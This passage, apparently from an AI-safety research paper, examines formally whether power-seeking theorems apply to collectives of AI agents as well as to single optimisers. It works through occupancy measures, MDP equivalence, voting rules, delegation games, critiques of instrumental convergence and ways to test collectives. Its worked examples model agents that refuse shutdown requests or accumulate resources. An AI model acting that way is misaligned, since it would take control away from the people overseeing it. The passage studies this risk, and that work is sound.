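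For power-seeking, the difference depends on the discount rate. With a 1% chance of leaving at each step, the collective spends about 8% of its discounted time off the path at γ = 0.9, about 50% at γ = 0.99, and all its time off the path in the long run. Theorem 6.13 concerns long-run behaviour, so a collective could agree with an optimiser on 99% of actions in every state and still end up in a completely different set of outcomes. This is also a reason to penalise changes in occupancy measures, rather than in action probabilities, when training a system not to exploit flaws in its reward function.

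### Matching from every starting state

The main advantage of action matching is that it covers states that are never reached. Occupancy matching can also cover these states if it is required from every starting state. For memoryless policies, a short derivation shows how close the two standards then become.

Let P be the matrix whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability of moving from s to s′ under a given joint policy. The entries of Pᵗ are the corresponding probabilities over t steps. Let M be the matrix whose row s is the visit distribution starting from s. Adding up the discounted probabilities gives

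M = I + γP + γ²P² + …,

where I is the identity matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying M by γP shifts every term along by one and removes the first, so MγP = M − I. Rearranging gives M(I − γP) = I, and therefore

M = (I − γP)⁻¹ and P = (I − M⁻¹)/γ.

The second formula computes P from M and γ alone. So if two memoryless joint policies have the same visit distribution from every starting state at even one discount rate, they have the same transition probabilities in every state.

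In the shutdown example, suppose J1 has the highest reward, the optimiser refuses the request and the collective complies. At γ = 0.9, their discounted times are as follows.

| Starting state | Optimiser | Collective |
|---|---|---|
| J1 | 10 in J1 | 10 in J1 |
| J2 | 10 in J2 | 10 in J2 |
| Q | 1 in Q, 9 in J1 | 1 in Q, 9 in off |
| Off | 10 in off | 10 in off |

The difference appears only in the row for Q. For the collective, row Q of M⁻¹ has 1 in the column for Q, −0.9 in the column for off and 0 elsewhere. Subtracting it from row Q of I leaves 0.9 in the column for off, and dividing by γ gives 1, which is the probability that the collective moves from Q to off.

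If both policies are deterministic and have equal transition probabilities, they choose the same action or equivalent actions in every state. Stochastic policies can have equal transition probabilities without doing so. Suppose one action leads to X, another to Y, and a third to either with equal probability. Choosing each of the first two half the time has the same effect as always choosing the third, although no two of these actions are equivalent.

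The match has to hold separately for each starting state. *Matching Multiple Experts* gives a game with three states in which the expert's and learner's policies have the same occupancy measure when averaged over a random starting state, and each spends a third of the time in each state. But the policies use different transitions, and because the rewards depend on actions, the expert earns 2/3 per step on average while the learner loses 1.

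An average can hide such a difference, as in a ring of three states where one policy always moves clockwise and another always moves anticlockwise. With a random start, both policies spend a third of their time in each state. Starting from a particular state at γ = 0.9, the clockwise policy spends 3.32 units of discounted time in the next state clockwise and 2.99 in the next state anticlockwise. These two values are swapped for the anticlockwise policy.

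A tester needs to cover only the states in which a disturbance could leave the system and the states it can then reach. To learn whether the collective shares the optimiser's tendency to refuse shutdown, the tester would also have to repeat the comparison from Q under each of the six reward functions.

The derivation doesn't cover collectives that remember past events. As the earlier waiting example showed, a policy with memory can have the same occupancy measure as a memoryless one and still behave differently in a single run. A collective could also comply with the first shutdown request and refuse the second. Placing it in Q with no history would reveal only the first response, so the tester would need to include the number of earlier requests in the state or start the comparison after different histories.

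## The case that the two decision problems must match

Two systems can choose the same action in every state and still differ in what they could have done, as with the collective that couldn't get permission to enter b2. POWER and the main conditions of the power-seeking theorems depend on option sets, so carrying them over from an optimiser to a collective requires comparing the two decision problems.

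### What an isomorphism preserves

Two decision problems are isomorphic if renaming the parts of one turns it into the other. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) defines this for teams with a shared reward. An isomorphism pairs the members, states, individual actions and observations of one problem one to one with those of the other. Paired joint actions in paired states must give the same reward and lead to paired next states and observations with the same probabilities. Paired states must also be equally likely at the start. A joint policy translated from one problem to the other has the same expected return in both.

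The power-seeking theorems vary the reward function, so the condition on rewards can be dropped. The remaining conditions preserve everything the theorems use. Every transition has the same probability in both problems, so a translated policy gives each state the same discounted time as the original policy gives that state's counterpart. Policies can be translated in both directions, so the option sets correspond exactly. POWER is then equal, provided that the distribution of rewards is renamed in the same way. Copies are also preserved, because if exchanging a with b1 turns one option set into part of another, exchanging their counterparts does the same in the second problem.

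Two environments can be isomorphic in Liu and Li's sense, meaning that a linear map carries one set of occupancy measures exactly onto the other, and still differ in POWER. Suppose a second cart environment replaces b1 with two states, and the cart must alternate between them forever. A linear map can split the time in b1 between these states, so the two sets of measures correspond. But the cart now earns roughly the average of two random rewards, which is less likely to be very high than a single random reward. With uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, the POWER of corridor R falls from 0.667 to 0.646.

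When every member sees the full state, a collective's problem is already the same as the central optimiser's. A single system with its own controls can face a different problem. In the earlier variant, two members push the cart, and it stays at the start whenever they disagree. By always disagreeing, they can keep it there forever, which a single driver who must turn left or right can't do. As γ approaches 1, the start's POWER is 4/5 for the pair (the expected maximum of four uniform draws) and 3/4 for the driver. Giving the driver a "wait" action removes the difference.

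Comparing the driver's problem with each member's separately would not work. If member 2 always pushes left, member 1 can only stay at the start or send the cart to a, so member 1's POWER at the start is 2/3. Garrido-Merchán calls the claim that one agent among several faces an MDP a "structural analogy", because it holds while the other agents' policies are fixed but not while those agents are learning.

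### Relabelling actions

Even with the "wait" action, the pair has four joint actions at the start and the driver has three, so no one-to-one renaming exists. An MDP homomorphism, as defined by Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, allows several actions to correspond to one. It consists of a map f from the states of one MDP to those of another and, for each state s, a map gₛ from the actions available in s to those available in f(s). Each map may send several items to one but must leave nothing out on the receiving side. For all states s and s′ and all actions a,

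P′(f(s), gₛ(a), f(s′)) = Σ P(s, a, s″), summed over every s″ with f(s″) = f(s′),

R′(f(s), gₛ(a)) = R(s, a).

In the cart example, "both push left" corresponds to the driver's "left", "both push right" to "right", and the two ways of disagreeing to "wait". The action map can differ from state to state. In Ravindran and Barto's grid example, moving east in one square corresponds to moving north in its mirror image.

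A policy for the second problem can also be "lifted" to the first. If the driver turns left with probability 0.8 and waits with probability 0.2, the standard lifted policy gives each way of disagreeing a probability of 0.1. Members who randomise separately can't produce that policy, because if they never both push right, one of them must always push left, which rules out one of the two disagreements. But Ravindran and Barto note that the probabilities of the two disagreements only need to add up to 0.2. Member 1 can therefore always push left while member 2 pushes left with probability 0.8.

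If f pairs the states one to one, a homomorphism without the reward condition preserves option sets, as an isomorphism does. It can fail to preserve them when f merges several states into one, which is how homomorphisms and the older idea of bisimulation make problems smaller.

### Bisimulation and rewards

A bisimulation groups the states of a system so that states in the same group behave alike. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) traces the probabilistic version to work by Larsen and Skou in 1991, which Givan, Dean and Greig extended to MDPs with rewards in 2003. In an MDP, two states in the same group must have, for each action, the same reward and the same probability of moving into each group. Several groupings may satisfy this condition, and the usual aim is to find the one with the fewest groups. An algorithm starts with all states in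 one group and splits groups until the condition holds.

Suppose a has reward 10, b1 and b2 each have reward 5, and every other state has reward 0. The first split groups the states by reward, putting a in one group, b1 and b2 in another, and the start, L and R in a third. The next split separates the states in the third group because they lead to different groups. States b1 and b2 stay together because both earn 5 forever. Merging them preserves values, as *BiPACE* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, points out for bisimilar states in general.

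The power-seeking theorems start from an MDP without rewards, where bisimulation is far too permissive. If the same actions are available in every state, all the states stay in one group, because every action leads back into that group with probability 1. The start, the corridors and the end states therefore count as equivalent. Ferns and colleagues give a four-state example in which all the states become equivalent when the only positive reward drops to zero. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, let the user choose the initial grouping, but starting with one group leads to the same result. Bisimulation would thus match a collective in a dead end with an optimiser that could reach a thousand outcomes.

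Adding a reward function makes the grouping specific to that function, while the theorems range over a whole orbit. Permuting the rewards 10, 5 and 5 changes which end states merge:

| Reward of a | Reward of b1 | Reward of b2 | End states that merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 | b1 and b2 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | a and b2 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | a and b1 |

No single merged model is valid for all three. The swapping argument compares reward functions in the same orbit, so it needs a model in which all three end states remain separate.

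If every state has a unique label, each state is equivalent only to itself, so no states merge. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) describes this grouping as trivially valid. Unique labels are still useful for comparing two environments. If both environments use the same labels, a bisimulation that covers every state is an isomorphism, because it pairs each state with a single counterpart and preserves all the transitions.

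### Merging outcomes changes the count

Before any rewards are assigned, swapping b1 and b2 leaves the cart's environment unchanged. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such symmetries to merge states into a smaller problem. The power-seeking theorems use the same kind of symmetry for the opposite purpose, because similar outcomes provide the extra permutations that favour one side.

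With b1 and b2 separate, going right is optimal for four of the six permutations of the rewards 10, 5 and 0. Merging them into one end state b leaves two outcomes, and going right is optimal for one of the two ways to assign any two different rewards to them. The POWER of corridor R falls from 2/3 to 1/2, the same as L's. Each corridor's option set now contains a copy of the other's, so Proposition 6.6 no longer distinguishes them.

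The loss grows with the number of merged outcomes. Turner and colleagues studied a small environment in which an agent can shut down or settle in any of three other states. They showed that avoiding shutdown maximises average reward for at least half of every orbit, and Turner and Tadepalli later raised this to at least three quarters. Merging the three other states into one called "still running" would reduce the guarantee to one half again.

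Merging b1 and b2 does no harm under a reward function that gives them the same reward, but it groups together reward functions from different orbits. Suppose the merged model's two rewards are 10 and 5. The two ways to assign them correspond to the full model's reward functions (10, 5, 5) and (5, 10, 10) on a, b1 and b2. No permutation turns one into the other, because the first contains one 10 and the second contains two. If we count only permutations among the end states, right beats left by two to one in the first orbit, and in the second orbit right wins once and ties twice. In the merged model, each side wins once.

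A comparison between a collective and an optimiser therefore has to model both in equal detail. Otherwise, the level of detail alone could make identical systems appear to have different tendencies, as when a modeller split end state a into three. Models built for planning may preserve even less than a homomorphism does. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) proves that some abstractions meet its exact standard for planning without coming from any homomorphism.

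### Approximate matches

Exact equivalence is fragile, because a tiny difference in a reward or probability breaks it. Ferns and colleagues therefore define a distance between states. With rewards between 0 and 1, a natural version is

d(s, s′) = maxₐ [(1 − γ) · |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + γ · W(s, s′, a)],

where W is the lowest cost of turning one next-state distribution into the other, if moving a unit of probability from state u to state v costs d(u, v). The distance appears on both sides, and repeated calculation finds the solution. If b1 has reward 0.50 and b2 has 0.51, then at γ = 0.9 their distance satisfies d = 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9d, so d is 0.01.

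A small distance may not stay small when rewards are permuted. If state a has reward 1, swapping its reward with b1's increases the distance between b1 and b2 to 0.49. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) extends the distance to states in two different MDPs. This is closer to what a comparison with an optimiser needs, but the comparison would still have to cover the whole orbit.

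Other recent work compares what happens under particular policies. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) and *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) both use distances that hold a policy fixed, and *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) compares the Markov chains that two policies, or two MDPs, produce. These distances don't depend on actions that the policies don't take, so they can be zero when the option sets differ. They can also be zero when the visit distributions differ. For example, if a and b1 both have reward 5 and every state on the way has reward 0, "left" and "right, then b1" produce the same sequence of rewards, so a distance based on rewards is zero between them.

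Ravindran and Barto bound the cost of planning with an approximate match. Let Kr be the largest error in any reward, Kp the largest total error in the probabilities of moving to each group of states, and δ the range of rewards in the simplified problem. A policy that is optimal there and then lifted to the original problem loses at most

(2/(1 − γ)) · (Kr + (γ/(1 − γ)) · δ · Kp/2).

The derivation needs only these error terms, so it also works for two separately built models whose states correspond one to one. Suppose the optimiser can stay in b1 forever, but in the collective's environment the cart slips from b1 to a with probability 0.001 per step. Let b1 have reward 1, b2 0.995 and every other state 0. At γ = 0.9, Kp is 0.002 and the bound is 0.18. The optimiser's plan of settling in b1 falls only about 0.035 short of the collective's best discounted return from corridor R. But the cart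 is certain to slip eventually, so the plan's long-run average reward is 0 per step, while settling in b2 would earn 0.995. Ravindran and Barto warn that the error can be unbounded when γ is 1. Theorem 6.13 concerns average reward, so even a close match at discount rates below 1 doesn't show that its conditions carry over.

Checking for a match can also take a lot of computation. In *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) give a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether two MDPs are equivalent, but prove that finding the smallest approximately equivalent MDP is NP-hard. Even a polynomial-time algorithm can be slow for a collective, because there are so many joint actions. Ten members with four actions each have 1,048,576 joint actions in every state.

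### What a collective could do and what it does

Agents facing equivalent decision problems may still choose differently. Treutlein and colleagues discuss a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and earn something only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the other pays 0.9. A central optimiser makes both players pull the same 1-paying lever. Two players trained separately may each settle on one of the nine at random, and then they agree one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. Players with no shared labels for the levers do better by both choosing the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one with its payoff. The joint options, and therefore the POWER, are the same in all three cases.

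POWER measures what the best policy could achieve, which may be far more than a real system can find. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that a player has the power to win. They define a second version of POWER that uses the policy the agent would actually produce for each reward function instead of the best one.

Their example has two intermediate states. The first leads to two end states that are easy to reach. The second leads to one that is easy to reach and two that can each be reached by only one of an astronomically large number of actions. With uniform rewards and a discount rate of 1, ordinary POWER is 2/3 in the first state and 3/4 in the second. For an agent that knows only the easy routes, policy-dependent POWER is 2/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second, so the order reverses. An isomorphism preserves ordinary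 POWER, but it preserves policy-dependent POWER only if the collective and the optimiser also produce corresponding policies for each reward function.

A claim about tendencies also needs a premise about how choices respond to rewards. The lever game has ten reward functions in its orbit, one for each lever that could give the 0.9 reward. Suppose two players always pull lever 1 by convention. They receive 1 under nine of the functions and 0.9 under the other, for an average of 0.99. Players who always choose the lever that gives 0.9 receive less, but they show the tendency towards the larger set, the other nine levers, because they choose one of those levers under nine of the ten functions. The players who follow the convention never do, even though their returns are closer to optimal.

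## Whether matching an optimiser once shows a tendency

The lever players who always pull lever 1 lack the tendency because they follow a fixed convention. A collective can also lack it because of the rule its members use to settle disagreements, and a single run may not show this.

### A rule that requires agreement

Suppose two members control the cart in the three-outcome example, and each ranks the end states from best to worst. The cart goes left to a unless both members rank the same right-hand end state, b1 or b2, above a. If both rank b1 and b2 above a, the cart goes to the one they both rank higher. If they disagree about which is higher, a coin toss decides.

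When the members have identical rankings, the cart goes left only if a comes first, as it does in two of the six possible rankings. In the other four, the cart goes right, to the members' shared favourite. The pair therefore matches a central optimiser across the whole orbit and shares its tendency to go right.

Now suppose that one member's ranking is the reverse of the other's. If one member prefers an end state to a, the other ranks it below a, so the cart goes left for all six rankings. Although the pair never goes right, each of its runs has the same visit distribution, at every discount rate, as a run by an optimiser that gives a the highest reward.

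If the members' rankings can differ in any way, there are 36 pairs of rankings. At least one member ranks a first in 20 of them, which is enough to send the cart left. In two more, one member prefers only b1 to a and the other prefers only b2. The cart therefore goes left for 22 of the 36 pairs, or 61%. With n members who rank the end states independently and at random, the probability of going right is

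2 × (1/2)ⁿ − (1/3)ⁿ.

The first term is the probability that everyone prefers b1 to a plus the probability that everyone prefers b2 to a. The second subtracts the probability that everyone ranks a last, which the first term counts twice. The result is 67% for one member, 39% for two, 21% for three and 6% for five.

The rule has this effect because it treats end state a differently from the other two. The earlier committee that followed a randomly drawn ballot treated all three alike and kept the two-to-one tendency, even though its members disagreed.

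If the default were changed so that the cart went to b1 unless both members preferred the same alternative, two members with opposed rankings would always end in b1. An optimiser that wanted a would still go to a.

A single run provides some evidence. Suppose an observer thinks identical and opposed rankings are equally likely, and knows nothing about which end states the members prefer. A run that ends in a is three times as likely if the rankings are opposed, so it raises the probability of opposed rankings from 1/2 to 3/4. In this case, a perfect match with an optimiser whose goal is a counts against the tendency. A run that ends on the right would rule out opposed rankings.

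### Alignment and capability in delegation games

Research on delegation examines how disagreement and poor coordination affect results. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models people, called principals, who each hand their decisions to an AI agent. The agents then interact.

In one example, two autonomous cars choose between a motorway and a seafront road. A car gets 6 from the motorway and 2 from the seafront if it is alone there, but only 3 and 0 if both cars choose the same road. The best average is 4, with one car on each road. But the motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so two cars that choose separately both take it and average 3.

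Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each between 0 and 1:

- Individual alignment compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are opposite.
- Individual capability is the share of the available range of utility that an agent secures, given what the others do.
- Collective alignment compares the agents' preferences with those of an imaginary agent that cares only about their average utility. It is 1 if all the agents have the same preferences.
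- Collective capability reflects how much the agents gain by cooperating. For cars that make no individual mistakes, it is 0 if they average 3 and 1 if they average 4.

Their main theorem limits how far the principals' average utility can fall below its maximum:

loss ≤ M + r × [E + (1 − C) × G] + R.

M depends on the misalignment between agents and principals. E is the harm that individual mistakes can do to the agents' worst equilibrium, where an equilibrium is an outcome in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. C is collective capability, and G is the gap between the agents' best average utility and their worst equilibrium. The factor r converts the agents' utility scale to the principals'. R corrects for cases where the agents' average weights the principals differently from the principals' own average. If the passengers have the same utilities as their cars,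 M, E and R are 0, and r and G are 1. The bound is then 1 − C, which equals the loss of 1 when both cars take the motorway.

Controlling each agent well does not guarantee a good outcome for the principals. Sourbut and colleagues construct a game with perfect individual alignment and capability whose only equilibrium gives an average utility close to the worst possible. They also simulated random games with about ten outcomes, varying one measure while holding the others at 0.9. The principals' average utility rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games.

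These results imply a sufficient condition for a tendency. If individual and collective capability are both 1, the agents always reach the highest average utility. Permuting the end states in every agent's utility function permutes the average in the same way, so the group behaves as an optimiser of that average. It therefore has the optimiser's tendency in any orbit where the best end state is always unique.

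Without perfect capability or a unique best end state, a small loss is little evidence of the tendency. Suppose each member of the pair that controls the cart gets a utility of 10 from its first choice, 5 from its second and 0 from its third. In the table, x, y and z are member 1's choices from best to worst, and each row covers the six ways of assigning a, b1 and b2 to them. The alignment figures are calculated by applying Sourbut and colleagues' formula to the three end states, with the normalisation from their experiments. The last column gives the average shortfall from the best average utility.

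| Member 2's ranking | Collective alignment | Cart goes left | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 1 | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| x, z, y | 0.5 | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| y, x, z | 0.5 | 4 of 6 | 0 |
| y, z, x | 0.13 | 4 of 6 | 0.83 |
| z, x, y | 0.13 | 4 of 6 | 0.83 |
| z, y, x | 0 | 6 of 6 | 0 |

With the rankings "x, z, y" and "y, x, z", the pair has the same collective alignment and loses nothing, but the tendencies are opposite. The second of these has two end states tied for the best average, and the tie-breaking rule picks a whenever a is one of them. With opposed rankings, all three end states average 5, so the pair loses nothing by always going left.

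Over all 36 pairs of rankings, the members get 96% of the highest possible average utility. They go left nearly twice as often as an optimiser of average utility that breaks ties at random.

### Goals that training leaves open

Counting all six rankings, or all 36 pairs, assumes that each is a goal the system might have had. Krakovna and Kramar use a narrower set, the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training. Their example is *CoinRun*, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behaviour in training. When testers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

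Their result about shutdown depends on the discount rate γ, because a state counts towards avoiding shutdown only if the agent can expect more than one discounted visit to it. Suppose an agent can reach a state in three steps and return to it every five steps. They give the first step full weight, so the discounted number of visits is γ²/(1 − γ⁵). This is 1.98 at γ = 0.9, so the state counts, but 0.59 at γ = 0.7, so it does not.

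Training may not determine how much the members of a collective agree. Suppose the two members trained only on tasks that rewarded them equally, and that a, b1 and b2 are new to them. The pair may have matched an optimiser in every training task, but the members could have learned to rank the new states differently. If training picks each member's ranking independently and at random, all 36 pairs of rankings are equally likely. The cart then goes left with probability 61%, compared with one third for an optimiser with a single random ranking.

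Whether this makes the collective safer depends on the default. Suppose a is shutdown, and b1 and b2 are two ways of carrying on.

| Decision-maker | Probability of shutdown |
|---|---|
| Optimiser with one random ranking | 33% |
| Pair, with shutdown as the default | 61% |
| Pair, with b1 as the default | 19% |

When b1 is the default, the pair ends at b1 for 22 of the 36 pairs of rankings, at a for 7 and at b2 for 7. The same rule can therefore make a collective either more or less likely to shut down than an optimiser.

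The assumption of random selection matters more for a collective than for one agent. If the same training gives both members the same ranking, the count is the same as for a single optimiser. Copies of one model might come close to this, but agents from different developers might not.

### What the theorems predict

Thorstad argues that even a well-founded tendency would not be enough to predict catastrophe. He separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The first does not imply the second, because agents have several goals at once. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it.

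He also objects that the theorems suggest that agents will avoid shutdown but don't show that they will try to disempower people. Shutdown avoidance helps to explain why people might fail to stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them. Power in Turner and colleagues' sense is the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent might want it in order to save whales. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly concludes that the argument from instrumental convergence, the idea that many final goals favour the same intermediate goals, needs substantial further assumptions to show that shutdown problems would be catastrophic.

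Thorstad thinks that capable systems learn which outcomes would be bad. To support this, he asked GPT-4o, a language model he describes as far from the best, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave moral reasons. Its refusal shows that the model could recognise the problem in conversation, but is weak evidence about what an agent would do during a long task.

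Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) raises five challenges to the theorems. The best reply is that a warning about power-seeking does not require an agent's goals to be random. Responding to Thorstad in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney says that the argument needs a default tendency to seek power and some doubt about whether training has removed it before deployment. A 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent, he says, would be more than enough to worry about. But this reply makes the argument depend much less on the theorems and more on the claim that alignment is hard, and Tarsney says it is unclear whether that claim is true.

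Thorstad's point about learned values carries over to a collective only if the collective has a suitable decision rule. Suppose each member independently has a 95% chance of learning to prefer shutdown when it should. If shutdown requires every member's agreement, the chance that all agree is 77% with five members and 36% with twenty. If any one member can trigger shutdown, failure to shut down is extremely unlikely even with five.

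Tarsney defends a limited version of the claim that most goals favour power. Suppose one choice makes available every probability distribution over outcomes that another does, and more. An agent that maximises expected utility, and whose utility function was generated without favouring any outcome, is then more likely to take the first choice. But many choices can't be ranked this way.

One of his examples has three outcomes and compares two kinds of control. The first lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each.

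| Agent's utilities | Ruling out one outcome | Favouring one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the first kind of control, and one that is hard to please prefers the second. Permuting the utilities within a row changes neither result. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing what sort of goals the agent is likely to have, as well as its options. A defender of the theorems can reply that training often provides this information. Tarsney's result is compatible with this reply, since it assumes near-total ignorance of the agent's goals.

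Tarsney expects his results to be more informative about agents that could gain near-absolute power than about agents in a world with many centres of power. A collective complicates this distinction, because its members may be able to do together what none of them can do alone. Under the agreement rule, one member can guarantee only end state a, while two who cooperate can bring about any of the three end states. Tarsney describes the opposite case, where everyone in a group ordering pizza defers to any suggestion, so each person alone can determine the toppings. His results don't show that a collective will seek near-absolute power if it could gain that power but can't agree on what to do with it.

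### Processes that changed goals do not redirect

A collective could lack an optimiser's tendency and still accumulate resources. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to play out whichever agents carry out the steps. One example is a group walking to a restaurant. Someone may get distracted and have to catch up with the rest, and different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives.

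Critch's main example is a story about companies that adopt software to automate management. Those that hold back fall behind, and the automated companies increasingly trade with one another. They eventually use up resources that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water. The story ends the same way in a version where engineering jobs disappear before management jobs, and in another where the banks also automate rather than lose the companies' business. Critch describes competitive pressure as a control loop that keeps production growing, and argues that fixing or shutting down individual systems may not stop it.

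These scenarios have no formal model or data behind them, but simple arithmetic shows how such a loop could work. Suppose two groups of companies start out the same size. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while the other spends part of its output on its owners' other goals and grows by 8%. The first group has 71% of the total after 50 years and 86% after 100. Permuting those other goals changes what the second group buys, but not how fast its share shrinks.

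The effect depends on the gap in growth rates and on whether anyone intervenes. With a gap of 0.1 percentage points, the first group would have only 52% after 100 years. The companies could also agree to limit reinvestment, which is close to Critch's proposal to reduce competitive pressure and make interactions more cooperative.

The retargeting theorem explains a tendency by showing that changing goals changes outcomes. In this example it doesn't, so the theorem gives no reason to expect accumulation, but accumulation happens anyway. Evidence that a collective fails the theorem's conditions therefore removes one argument for expecting it to gain power, but doesn't show that it is safe. The pair with opposed rankings is a smaller example. If carrying on is the default, the pair never shuts down, whatever the rankings are.

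### Testing a collective under permuted goals

The direct way to test whether a particular system has a tendency is to change its goals and record where it ends up. In the three-outcome example, a tester would assign the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to the end states in each of the six possible orders, run the collective several times under each order, and record the end state each time. The tester would then count the goals under which the collective favours each side.

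A few runs per goal can be enough. Suppose the collective reaches the best end state with probability p, which is above one half, and that the runs are independent. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, gives

probability that at most half of N runs reach the best end state ≤ e^(−2N(p − 1/2)²).

With p = 0.9 and N = 15, this is e^(−4.8), or about 0.8%. Adding this bound over the six goals gives at most about a 5% chance that the majority of runs is misleading for any of them. The whole test takes 90 runs. The inequality is cautious, since an exact calculation gives about 1.6% across the six goals with only seven runs per goal. But the number of runs needed grows quickly as p approaches one half. With p = 0.6, the inequality requires 240 runs per goal for the same 5% bound.

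Ten end states can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, too many to test them all. A tester could instead draw orders at random and run the collective once under each. With 185 draws, the observed share of runs that go right is within 10 percentage points of the true average with 95% confidence. This share measures how often the collective goes right, which is not quite the same as the number of goals under which it favours right.

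A tendency has to hold in every orbit, so a test with one set of reward values can refute it but can't fully establish it. The tester also has to reset the members' memories between runs, or the runs may not be independent.

The result also depends on whose goals the tester changes. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent built on a large language model (LLM) may put its own role ahead of the overall task. In one example, an agent that checks answers is too reluctant to accept any that are open to doubt. If the tester changes the overall goal but not the checker's role, the new goal may never affect the outcome, because the checker can in effect veto any answer and the default is "no answer". Running the test once with a new overall goal and once with new goals for every member would show whether this is happening.

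Measuring capability requires further runs because, as Sourbut and colleagues point out, observing agents only as a group does not show how well they would do alone. Their method for estimating individual and collective capability needs observations of the agents acting both separately and together. In their simulations, alignment was much easier to estimate than capability.

No one appears to have published a test of this kind on a collective. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using their test of collective agency to identify the objective that a group of LLM agents seems to pursue. They also show that their causal framework can rule out collective agency under some conditions, which might help show that a debate between AI systems isn't serving a hidden goal. Finding an apparent objective is a step towards the test, but the tester would still have to change the goals and see whether the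 objective changes with them.

The closest experiment concerns a single agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed an LLM agent in a fully visible grid world and gave it the task of reaching a goal. The agent performed about as well when the researchers changed the layout in ways that kept the task equally difficult. This is similar to relabelling the states, although the agent's task was still to reach the goal. The agent was also sensitive to irrelevant features that looked like goals. A test with permuted goals would have to control for such features, because an end state that looks like a goal could attract the agents under all six reward functions.

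## Whether a collective with divided knowledge has an optimiser's options

The members of a collective can share one goal and pursue it as well as possible, yet still do worse than a central optimiser because no member sees the whole state. The power-seeking theorems have conditions on option sets, so if dividing knowledge of the state among the members removes some options, a theorem that applies to the optimiser may not apply to the collective.

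### When every member sees the full state

As shown earlier, a collective whose members all see the full state has the same option set as the central optimiser, and therefore the same POWER. This is because any deterministic joint policy splits into one policy per member. With three states, for example, two members with two actions each have 2³ × 2³ = 64 pairs of policies, and an optimiser with four joint actions has 4³ = 64 policies.

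The argument fails if some member can't see the full state. If member 1 can't distinguish state s from state s′, the collective can't carry out any joint policy that requires member 1 to act differently in the two. Memory or communication may make up for this, but not always.

Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which two rescuers look for a victim who is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is correct with probability 0.8 and then enters a door. They score 10 if both choose the right door and −10 if both choose the wrong one, and they pay a penalty if they split up. A planner who sees both signals sends both rescuers through the door the signals agree on, or together through either door if the signals conflict, and scores 6 on average.

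If each rescuer follows its own signal, they split up 32% of the time and score an average of 6 minus 0.32 times the penalty. With a penalty of 2, they average 5.36, which is the best they can do. With a penalty of 20, they would average −0.4, so they do better to ignore their signals and always enter the same door, which averages 0. The best strategy changes when the penalty reaches 18.75. Because the penalty is part of the reward function, the same collective in the same environment can nearly match an optimiser under one goal and fall far short under another.

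### Randomisation and the coordinator

Members might try to make up for missing knowledge by randomising. Khan and Subramanian prove which kinds of randomisation can produce the same occupancy measures. They study teams that must minimise one cost while keeping others below a limit, where a randomised plan can do better than every deterministic one.

They consider three ways for members to randomise independently:

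- Each member draws a random action at every step.
- Each member draws a complete deterministic policy before the start and then follows it.
- Each member draws a randomised policy before the start and then follows it.

All three give the same set of occupancy measures. To replace an initial draw with step-by-step draws, a member takes each action with the probability that the original procedure would have taken it, given everything the member has seen and done. The members' draws are independent, so these probabilities multiply, and each member can calculate its own factor without knowing the others' private information.

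The replacement requires memory. Suppose a member tosses a coin at the start to choose between "always push left" and "always push right". It can imitate this step by step by tossing the coin at the first step and repeating its first action from then on, but only if it remembers that action.

When members share a random draw, the set of achievable occupancy measures is again the same whether the draw selects deterministic or randomised policies. This set is convex and can be larger than the set for independent draws, as in the earlier example of the cart and the shared coin.

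Khan and Subramanian's last result uses a coordinator, an imaginary agent who knows only what all the members know. The right action for a member may depend on that member's private information, so the coordinator gives each member a rule, called a prescription, that turns private information into an action. If the number of possible observations is finite, the coordinator can produce exactly the same occupancy measures as members with a shared random draw.

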